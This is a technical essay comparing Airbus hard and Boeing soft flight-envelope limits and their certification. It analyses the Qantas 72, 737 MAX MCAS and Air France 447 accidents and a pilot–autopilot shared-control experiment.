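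Advocates of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control from 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. The example only partly supports their case, because a hard limit on bank might well have prevented the dive.

Some simple physics shows where the two philosophies really differ. The largest load factor a wing can produce is roughly

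n = (V ÷ Vₛ)²

where V is the airspeed and Vₛ the stalling speed in level flight. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, n is 1.69. The usual structural limit for an airliner is 2.5, which the wing can reach only above about 1.58 times the stalling speed. Below that speed the stall comes first, and the right to pull past it is worth almost nothing, because lift falls on the other side. Boeing's soft limit gains the pilot at most the small gap between Airbus's maximum angle and the angle of greatest lift.

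Above that speed, the argument for soft limits is much stronger. The rules require an airframe to withstand one and a half times its limit load without breaking, or 3.75 g for a limit of 2.5 g. The radius of a pull-up from level flight is V² ÷ (g(n − 1)), so pulling 3 g instead of 2.5 g reduces the radius by a quarter. That could be enough to clear a ridge, but it might damage the aircraft. A simulator comparison of escape manoeuvres would therefore probably favour Airbus at approach speed, but might favour Boeing at higher speeds.

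The difference is hardly noticeable in ordinary flight. Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot who spoke to the same audience as Carriker, described the Airbus sidestick and the 787's controls in much the same terms. He expected future designs from both companies to keep some basic protection even after failures.

### Certifying a limit that the rules did not foresee

The ordinary design rules for large aeroplanes are written for aircraft that a pilot can stall. They require the manufacturer to measure the stall speed and to provide a warning before the aircraft reaches it. These requirements do not fit an aircraft that will not stall while its computers are working.

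Under American law, the FAA writes special conditions for a design when its rules do not cover a novel feature. These extra requirements must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR explain that the existing standards suited less advanced protections, such as stick shakers and stick pushers.

The conditions make the hard limit something a test pilot can demonstrate. The manufacturer must show that no manoeuvre by the pilot leads to a stall, and that the system protects against gusts and wind shear at low speed. Test pilots pull the stick to its stop in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with the engines idling and with power on, and hold it there until the aircraft settles. They repeat this with faster entries. With the kind of ice that builds up before the anti-icing system starts to work, they must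 hold the stick fully back for at least three seconds.

The XLR has two speeds in place of a single stall speed. The first is the minimum steady speed with the protection working and the stick held fully back. The second is a reference stall speed. To determine it, the manufacturer may adjust the protection to allow a higher angle of attack than airline pilots can reach. This keeps the reference speed tied to the aerodynamic stall, on which the safety margins for take-off and landing depend.

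If the design meets all these requirements, it needs no stall warning in normal operation. The warning must return after any failure of the protection that the manufacturer cannot show to be extremely improbable. The safety case therefore relies on the pilot to prevent a stall only after the protection fails. The pilot must then recognise the warning and recover, possibly after years of flying an aircraft that could not stall.

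The FAA has written special conditions for envelope protection one model at a time, and the A350 needed several. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on high incidence cover its stall protection and alpha floor. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on high speed cover a system that "limits nose-down pilot authority" above the design cruising speed. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2018) deal with the A330neo. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) for a Bombardier airliner show that hard protection isn't limited to Airbus designs.

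In 2017 a working group on flight testing proposed permanent wording for the rules. Boeing cited the proposal repeatedly in its comments on the XLR draft, for instance when it asked for faster entries in icing, at 3 knots per second, as on the A350. The FAA kept 2 knots per second because it had accepted that rate for the A321neo, from which the XLR derives. Two aircraft from one manufacturer can therefore undergo different tests of the same protection. This makes the conditions a poor guide to what the next design will have to prove, though there may be good engineering reasons for the difference.

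Nearly all of these tests check whether the protection acts when it should. The conditions address a protection that acts when it should not by referring to section 25.1309 and its table of severities and probabilities. An A330 incident in 2008 tested that part of the certification system in practice.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth. Three identical units measured the aircraft's movement and the air around it, and each sent its own reading of the angle of attack to the flight-control computers. According to the ATSB, one unit began to send brief false values labelled as valid. The autopilot disconnected within seconds, and the captain flew by hand while stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. He distrusted his own display and used the standby instruments and the first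 officer's display.

About two minutes after the first spikes, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but for about 1.8 seconds the stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he regained control and started climbing. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, more gently, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

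One bad unit could affect the result even though the computers had three values of angle of attack to compare and two were right. Normally they used the average of values 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the median of all three, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds instead. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they permanently rejected that unit. But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they used the current average of values 1 and 2 once without comparing it with anything.

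A short spike started a 1.2-second timer but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the timer ran out, and the computers used it. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with a false angle-of-attack reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3, which average to about 26 degrees. That would be far beyond the stall angle for an aircraft in cruise, so the computers pushed the nose down.

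On Flight 72, the hard stall limit supplied only 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement. The other 6 came from a separate function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers. During the second event, the system dropped to alternate law, which removed the stall limit, and the high-Mach function alone produced the dive. Flight 72 is therefore relevant to any automatic function that can move the elevator against the pilot's commands, and a soft stall limit alone would not have prevented the accident.

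Airbus introduced the gap in the algorithm while fixing an earlier problem. It had first used the A320's method, but on a test flight in December 1991 two sensors on one side of an A340 gave wrong readings at the same time and outvoted the correct one. The redesign introduced the 1.2-second hold. Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested the change without finding the new weakness. The European regulator told the ATSB that an authority would not usually look closely at a change of this kind.

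The safety assessment had identified the danger, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". It graded this as hazardous and so claimed no credit for pilot intervention. Its error was to list only one cause, two units failing together, with a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The A330 and the related A340 had flown over 28 million hours with one such event, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB concluded that this was acceptable for a hazardous effect, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷. That rate is also about 36 times Airbus's own objective. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the record does not prove that the design met even the 10⁻⁷ limit.

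The evidence better supported the "hazardous" grade. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed two seconds of high readings before it acted, longer than any spike could last without the computers rejecting the unit. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilot did nothing. Airbus's restrictions on the automation near the ground protected the aircraft without relying on anyone's reactions.

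The crew still had formal authority to disconnect the autopilot, change the source of their displays and switch off computers. Pressing the overhead-panel button that shut off air data from the faulty unit would probably have ended the danger. But the messages indicated a fault in the half of the unit that measures motion, and the prescribed action changed the source for the captain's display. Nearly 40 minutes after the first upset, the crew switched off one flight-control computer on advice from the airline's engineers, but the warnings continued.

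Airbus first issued a crew procedure for the fault and then redesigned the algorithm. According to the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), false data from any one unit can no longer affect the algorithm.

### What each design leaves to the crew

Airbus decided that no pilot needs to exceed the limit while the computers are working properly. If they are not, the crew must notice the fault and find the right switch to override the protection, because force on the controls will not do it. That diagnosis takes much longer than 1.8 seconds. In December 2014, after blocked sensors had sent a Lufthansa A321 into a descent, the European regulator ordered a procedure for crews who cannot stop the nose from dropping even with full back stick. They must switch off two of the three air data sources, which forces the aircraft out of normal law and removes the protection altogether.

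Boeing chose where the control column begins to resist and how strongly, but left the crew to decide whether to pull past that resistance. A pilot can therefore override a false limit without first diagnosing the fault. A confused pilot can also override a correct limit, so Boeing's approach depends on pilots correctly interpreting the force on the column under stress.

Soft limits don't protect an aircraft from bad data either. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth received false acceleration values from its reference unit. The aircraft pitched up and slowed from 270 to 158 knots, and the stick shaker activated. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, and when the autothrottle added thrust, he pulled the levers back by hand. Unlike the Qantas captain, he could override each system as it acted, although an Airbus pilot can disconnect an autopilot just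 as easily. The Malaysian crew also had to work out that the instruments were wrong while stall and overspeed warnings contradicted each other.

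## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Boeing lets pilots overpower the automation at the limits of the flight envelope, but the 737 MAX had a function that could keep moving the horizontal tail against the pilot's inputs. Boeing's safety case assumed the pilot would stop this within seconds. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second accident.

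### What MCAS did

A 737 pilot controls pitch with two surfaces at the tail. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal tail. Switches on the control wheel trim the stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of the elevator, so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. If the stabiliser moves far enough nose-down, the elevator can no longer hold the nose up.

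The MAX has larger engines than previous 737s, and at high angles of attack their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The NTSB's recommendation report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019) describes how it worked. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down, then moved it back when the angle fell. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

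The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that MCAS used the stabiliser for an unusual purpose, to change how the column felt to the pilot rather than to trim the aircraft. The panel, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, believed that FAA specialists would have asked for further analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

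The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time (Congressional Research Service, *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, 2019). It moved the stabiliser without comparing the two readings.

MCAS also bypassed an older safeguard. According to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a pilot of an earlier Boeing could stop a runaway stabiliser by moving the column the other way, which triggered a switch that cut off the trim. MCAS had to override that switch because the pilot would normally be pulling back when MCAS was needed. A pilot who pulled back against a false activation therefore lost a safeguard that had worked on Boeing jets for decades.

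### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where a small stabiliser movement has a large effect. Flight tests showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the limit on this movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the original safety assessment had specified.

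The flight recorder data support the larger figure. The joint review gives the MCAS trim rate as 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees should take about 9.3 seconds. The first automatic movements lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's system safety assessment stopped at revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing did not revise the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the 2016 change and left its severity rating unchanged, but the review panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after C.

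A separate test of how the aircraft handled out of trim was also too mild. Boeing used a stabiliser error of 0.6 degrees, the amount ordinary electric trim would produce in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS would have produced an error of 0.81 degrees in the same time, and a full activation would have produced more than four times the tested error.

Around the time of revision D, the description of MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual. The panel found no formal process for getting agreement from all the disciplines involved. As a result, neither the pilots nor the FAA board that decides what training they need was fully aware of the function.

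### The four-second pilot

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation, even to its full authority, as a major hazard in the normal flight envelope. This classification depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use trim to relieve any heavy force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance.

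The assumptions allowed pilots one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting these times and found none. The three seconds came from guidance for test flights that dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Under that guidance, test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a failure before responding, to simulate a less prepared pilot. But test pilots know which failure is coming and what to do. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than the default of one second. The panel cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they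 expected the event.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to study the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

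On the accident flights, though, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Each disagreement has its own alert and checklist. The turning trim wheel was a weak clue, because on a 737 it often turns by itself in normal flight. The simulator pilots had one problem and an obvious procedure for it, whereas an airline crew would first have to decide which of several problems mattered most.

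An assessment of the whole aircraft might have caught this. Boeing had analyzed single and multiple failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors the analysis covered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, no one examined how MCAS changed the milder case, in which a single sensor gives false readings. Similarly, the Airbus A330 assessment had identified a dangerous pitch-down but listed only a double failure as its cause.

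Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim each time. If the crew restores c degrees after each activation of 2.5 degrees, the error after n cycles is

E = n × (2.5 − c)

If the crew reverses the full 2.5 degrees of trim after each MCAS activation, the aircraft returns to trim however often MCAS acts. If the crew reverses only 1.5 degrees each time, the aircraft is three degrees out of trim after three cycles. Using the trim switches also allows MCAS to act again five seconds later, so a pilot who makes small corrections can end up further out of trim than one who makes none.

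The rating of major did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously, according to the Indonesian investigators' conclusion quoted by AirInsight. For a rarely used part of the flight envelope, Boeing rated the same failure as hazardous, which requires a probability no higher than 10⁻⁷. According to the joint review, Boeing reached that figure by multiplying the probability of the system failure by a 10⁻³ chance that the aircraft would be flying in that part of the envelope, so the probability of the system failure itself could be as high as 10⁻⁴. The review panel said this was not a standard way of showing compliance.

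The FAA at first kept review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45. The documents that reached the FAA spread the description of MCAS over several reports and did not make its inputs or limits clear. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

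### Six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Its reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the one on the right. The captain's stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude displayed on his side fell below those on the first officer's.

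MCAS first moved the stabiliser after the crew had retracted the flaps. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the stabiliser's position at each step, with lower numbers meaning further nose-down.

| Point in the flight | Stabiliser position (units) |
|---|---|
| Before the first activation | 4.6 |
| After nine seconds of MCAS | 2.1 |
| After the captain's first correction | 2.4 |
| After the second activation | 0.4 |
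| After the captain's second correction | 2.3 |

The captain began his first correction twelve seconds after the stabiliser started to move and about three seconds after it stopped. He restored only 0.3 units. His second correction reversed almost all of the second activation but left the first largely uncorrected.

The pilots then discussed the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser, and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser again, less than a minute after it had first done so. But the aircraft's trim was still 2.3 units nose-down from where it had started, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns. The switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could move the stabiliser only by turning the trim wheel by hand. According to the joint review, this takes more force the faster the aircraft flies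 and the further it is out of trim. The thrust was still at its take-off setting, and the speed was rising. The first officer tried the wheel and said that it was not working.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim, so the cutout switches were probably back in their normal position. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

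### The runaway-stabiliser procedure

Some pilots have argued that these crews did not need to know about MCAS, because every 737 pilot learns a procedure for a runaway stabiliser that applies whatever the cause. The pilot holds the column firmly, disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, sets the cutout switches and trims by hand.

Good evidence supports this view. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same false reading, about 20 degrees too high. They set the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed at their destination. In its 2022 comments on the Ethiopian final report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air accident. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing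 crash* reports that the replacement sensor was off by about 21 degrees and that the engineer had not recorded the required test values. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report.

Even the flight that landed safely is poor support for Boeing's assumption. According to ThePrint, its crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, 55 times the four seconds assumed in the safety case. The captain put the switches back to normal, saw the problem return and cut the trim off again. The crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit.

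One reason for the delay is that MCAS did not behave much like the failure described in the procedure. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS ran for about ten seconds, stopped and responded to the trim switches, then started again. On the Lion Air accident flight it activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time with electric trim until the last few activations. This was the response Boeing's third assumption required, although it sometimes took them as long as eight seconds. They never reached the procedure in the fourth assumption.

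The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but they did so before restoring the trim. After the first accident, the FAA had sent operators an emergency directive telling crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in cutout. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA make sure the manual put enough emphasis on trimming electrically before using the switches. It also found that MAX training did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects the force needed to turn the trim wheel, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

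Three crews are known to have met this failure in airline service, and two lost the aircraft. Three cases are far too few to measure how often pilots would fail, but if they are treated as independent, the lower 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 14%. An FAA risk analysis after the Lion Air accident, which a U.S. House committee later made public, assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. It still predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the design was not changed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

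The NTSB may well be right that a crew could have saved Flight 302. But a severity grade of major was justified only if ordinary crews would almost always save the aircraft in that situation.

### ASR-19-01 and the redesign

The NTSB issued ASR-19-01 on 26 September 2019, before either investigation had finished, because the FAA was still certifying aircraft by the same process. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews in both accidents had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

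The report makes seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require Boeing to reassess every 737 MAX failure for which it had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control movement, this time considering all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Other manufacturers should do the same for their American-certified airliners, and the FAA should notify foreign regulators. The FAA should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show a crew which of several alerts to deal with first, and then require such systems on airliners.

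A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification did not require them.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to rely less on the pilot. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the trim authority among the safety issues. According to Boeing, MCAS now needs both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that the pilot can always override it with the column. A pilot who responds late or trims only partly can therefore still control the aircraft. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board also accepted Boeing's account of how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft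 relate to those for each system.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required simulator training. European regulators followed in January 2021 and also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The stick shaker was one of the distractions that the original simulator tests had left out.

### The law since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, the FAA must review and validate the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature on an airliner before it can delegate approval of that feature. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. The Act also required the FAA to write regulations under which the maker of a modified airliner assesses each significant change using "realistic pilot response times"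 and updates the assessment when the design changes again. Such a rule would have applied to MCAS when its authority grew in 2016.

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew alerting system after the end of 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and to retrofit both to MAX aircraft already in service.

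The FAA's main rule change since then, in force since September 2024, revised section 25.1309 and related rules. An advisory group had proposed much of it more than 20 years earlier, and the joint review had urged the FAA to hurry. The revised section requires that crews receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act on it, and that designs minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. It does not specify how long a pilot takes to respond. The accompanying guidance still allows credit for pilot action but provides no measured times to replace the old assumptions of one and three seconds. Manufacturers must now show the FAA more of their reasoning about pilots, but the supporting evidence that the NTSB wanted must still come from their own tests.

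## Handing control back to the crew: Air France 447 and shared-control experiments

Crews on the 737 MAX had to stop an automatic function that kept acting. On Air France Flight 447, two pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves when the automation stopped after hours of flying it. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night, and four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

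### The first minute without the autopilot

The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, which recovered the flight recorders almost two years after the crash. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot flying the aircraft had 807 hours on the type, and the copilot monitoring him had 4,479.

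At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings give the airspeed. The A330 has three speed sources, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle value. They can reject one bad source, but not several that fail together. If the two remaining sources disagree too much, or the middle value falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to a form of alternate law that has no hard stall limit. The autopilot and autothrust also need consistent speeds, so they disconnected.

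| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 2 | The aircraft has rolled 8.4 degrees without any pilot input |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly as the nose rises |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
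| 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 | Impact |

The pilot took over immediately, but the aircraft now responded differently. In roll, his stick moved the control surfaces directly, which was unfamiliar, and he moved the stick almost from stop to stop. In pitch, the stick still commanded load factor, so the aircraft would have stayed close to level with hardly any input. He raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it gained height. In cruise it had been only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack, or 40 knots, from the stall warning.

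The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain. The autopilot disconnection startled him, and the false speed readings had also made his displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet. The investigators could not say why he kept pulling, but they listed several possibilities, including his concentration on the roll and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

In a conventional aircraft, he might have felt the stall approaching through the stick, because a pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft slows. The A330 in alternate law does not require this, and with too little thrust it can slow down and stall without any stick input. Certification authorities had accepted this behaviour partly because envelope protection normally makes it harmless. On Flight 447, the failure that put the aircraft into alternate law also removed that protection.

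### What the displays showed

A monitor in the flight-control computers detected the blockage of several probes, as designed. The crew's screen showed messages about the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, but none about unreliable airspeed. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Both copilots noticed the speed problem, but neither called for the procedure for it.

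The flight director, which draws bars on the main display to show a pilot where to point the nose, also came back automatically. Its bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and reappeared when two of them matched again, whereas the pilots would have had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot or autothrust. Four seconds before the long stall warning, the bars returned with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. On Airbus aircraft, the vertical speed mode normally takes as its target the aircraft's vertical speed when the mode engages, so the target was probably the existing climb, which the guidance should have corrected. BEA thought the pilot had probably followed the bars, and it questioned whether they should reappear automatically.

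The stall warning had a similar weakness. To prevent false alarms, its logic ignored the angle-of-attack sensors when all measured speeds were below 60 knots, so the warning stopped deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The captain, who had just come in, heard it stop and start without knowing what had happened earlier.

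BEA also explains that the safety model relied on crews to regain control by hand, identify the speed problem, apply the right procedure and react to a stall warning within a few seconds. In earlier speed failures on A330s and A340s in cruise, none of the crews applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard the stall warning considered it irrelevant. These flights continued safely because the blockages were short and the aircraft stayed close to their cruising attitude and thrust. The pilots' response had looked adequate in service, although they had hardly ever responded as the safety model required.

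### The missing step

When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand, manage the thrust, adapt to a new control law and find the fault all at once. The automation did not hold the aircraft steady while they worked out what was wrong.

Such a stage was probably feasible, because pitch attitude and engine thrust do not depend on the Pitot probes. An autopilot could hold known values of both, as pilots are supposed to do when the speeds are unreliable. Ice crystals usually block the probes for only a minute or two, and on Flight 447 the left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds. Leaving the controls where they were would not have been enough, because the autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. When it disconnected, the engines stayed at about 84% of their rated fan speed, while level flight needed 95%.

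AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* describes a separate proposal by Eric Geiselman and three colleagues, whose two-part study examined Flight 447 and the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo in the same year. They want the autopilot to warn the pilot before it disengages, and to hand over only once the pilot has acknowledged taking control. Current rules require the warning only after the autopilot disengages, which Geiselman compared to a pilot suddenly throwing up his hands and shouting "Your plane!" at the copilot.

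The acknowledgement itself would probably have changed little on Flight 447. The pilot announced within about a second that he had control, and his colleague confirmed it. He would surely have pressed a button just as quickly. What the crew lacked was an explanation and some time, and a delayed handover provides time only if the autopilot can still fly safely while it waits. The designer must also decide what happens if nobody answers. An autopilot that waits for consent would have to continue outside its certified capability, and one that disconnects after a time limit brings back the original problem, though with some warning. (The computer scientist John Rushby wants automation that does not give up in such situations at all.)

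The proposal suits the Colgan accident better. The aircraft had been slowing for some seconds before its stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected, so a warning could have come earlier, while the aircraft still had airspeed to spare.

### Capacity for Maneuver

Any earlier warning needs a signal that the autopilot is approaching its limits. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, use one called Capacity for Maneuver (CfM), the actuator capacity that remains for bringing the aircraft to safety. An actuator is the device that moves a control surface, and it can move it only so far. If u is the commanded deflection and uₘₐₓ the limit, the remaining fraction is

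c = 1 − |u| ÷ uₘₐₓ

With a limit of 3 units and a command of 2.4, c is 0.2. If there are several actuators, the one with the least reserve counts. The overall score takes the root mean square of c from the failure to the end of the run, which is an average that gives large values more weight, and divides it by a desired reserve:

CfM = rms(c) ÷ (δ × uₘₐₓ)

Here δ is the share of the travel that the designer wants to keep as a buffer. It was 0.25 in these experiments, so the buffer was the last quarter of the travel.

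Showing pilots this quantity could help with Bainbridge's concern that automatic controllers can hide a growing fault. As the controller compensates for the fault, the aircraft stays on course but the control surface moves closer to its stop. A pilot who can see how much travel remains can therefore tell that the controller is compensating.

A CfM warning would not have helped on Flight 447. The aircraft was in level cruise, and nothing suggests that its control surfaces were near their limits when the autopilot disconnected. The automation instead lacked reliable airspeed data. CfM can warn of damage, icing or a weak actuator, but a loss of such data requires a different signal.

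Eraslan and colleagues apply the term "shared control" to three arrangements: the pilot takes over from the autopilot, supervises it, or acts on the controls together with it. Only the last is shared control in the narrower sense. They tested only the first two because nobody had shown that the third helps after severe failures.

### Taking over on a signal

In the takeover design, a simple autopilot flies until CfM changes unusually fast. With r as its rate of change, a as the average rate in normal flight and s as the standard deviation, the trigger is

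F = (r − a) ÷ 3s

The pilot takes over when F, after smoothing, reaches 1 or −1, which means the rate is three standard deviations from normal. For the more severe failure tested, the normal rate (a) was 0.028 and the standard deviation (s) was 0.038, so the thresholds were about 0.142 and −0.086.

Fifteen people took part. One was an airline pilot with 2,600 flying hours, and most of the others were university students. Each sat at a laptop and used a joystick to keep a blue ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down. The autopilot did this until the simulated aircraft suddenly became more sluggish and started responding 0.2 seconds late. A sound then signaled the subject to take over. It came immediately after this change, 1.1 seconds after it, when the CfM trigger fired, or 5.5 seconds after it.

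| After the failure | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure | CfM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot continues alone | 478 | no value | 8.92 |
| Subject takes over, immediate alarm | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Subject takes over, alarm from CfM trigger | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |
| Subject takes over, late alarm | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |

The rise in error is measured from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it. Taking over on the CfM signal reduced the overall error by 27% compared with leaving the autopilot in control. This was not measurably better than an immediate takeover, since the difference of 6 is smaller than the standard error of either figure, about 15, but the transition was much smoother. Perhaps subjects who got an immediate alarm took over before they could see anything to correct.

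The advantage disappeared when the failure was milder. Error rose by about 200 regardless of when the alarm came, but only three people took part in that version.

The CfM column needs caution because its scores exceed the maximum the published formula allows. With the stated limit of 3 and buffer of 0.25, that maximum is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, but the scores run from 6.80 to 8.92. They may use a different scale, in which case only their order is meaningful. The autopilot has the highest score because it hardly used the controls while the aircraft strayed from its path. A large reserve does not help if the automation fails to use it, so CfM alone cannot show that an aircraft is safe.

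The experiment also did not test whether pilots can sense, without an alarm, when to take over. Eraslan and colleagues assume that pilots do this by watching CfM, but their subjects waited for an alarm that the experimenters had set. The results are therefore relevant to when an alarm should sound. The subjects, who had one task and kept a hand on the joystick, reacted in about one second. The pilot on Flight 447 reacted about as quickly, so his reaction time was not the problem.

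### Supervising an adaptive autopilot

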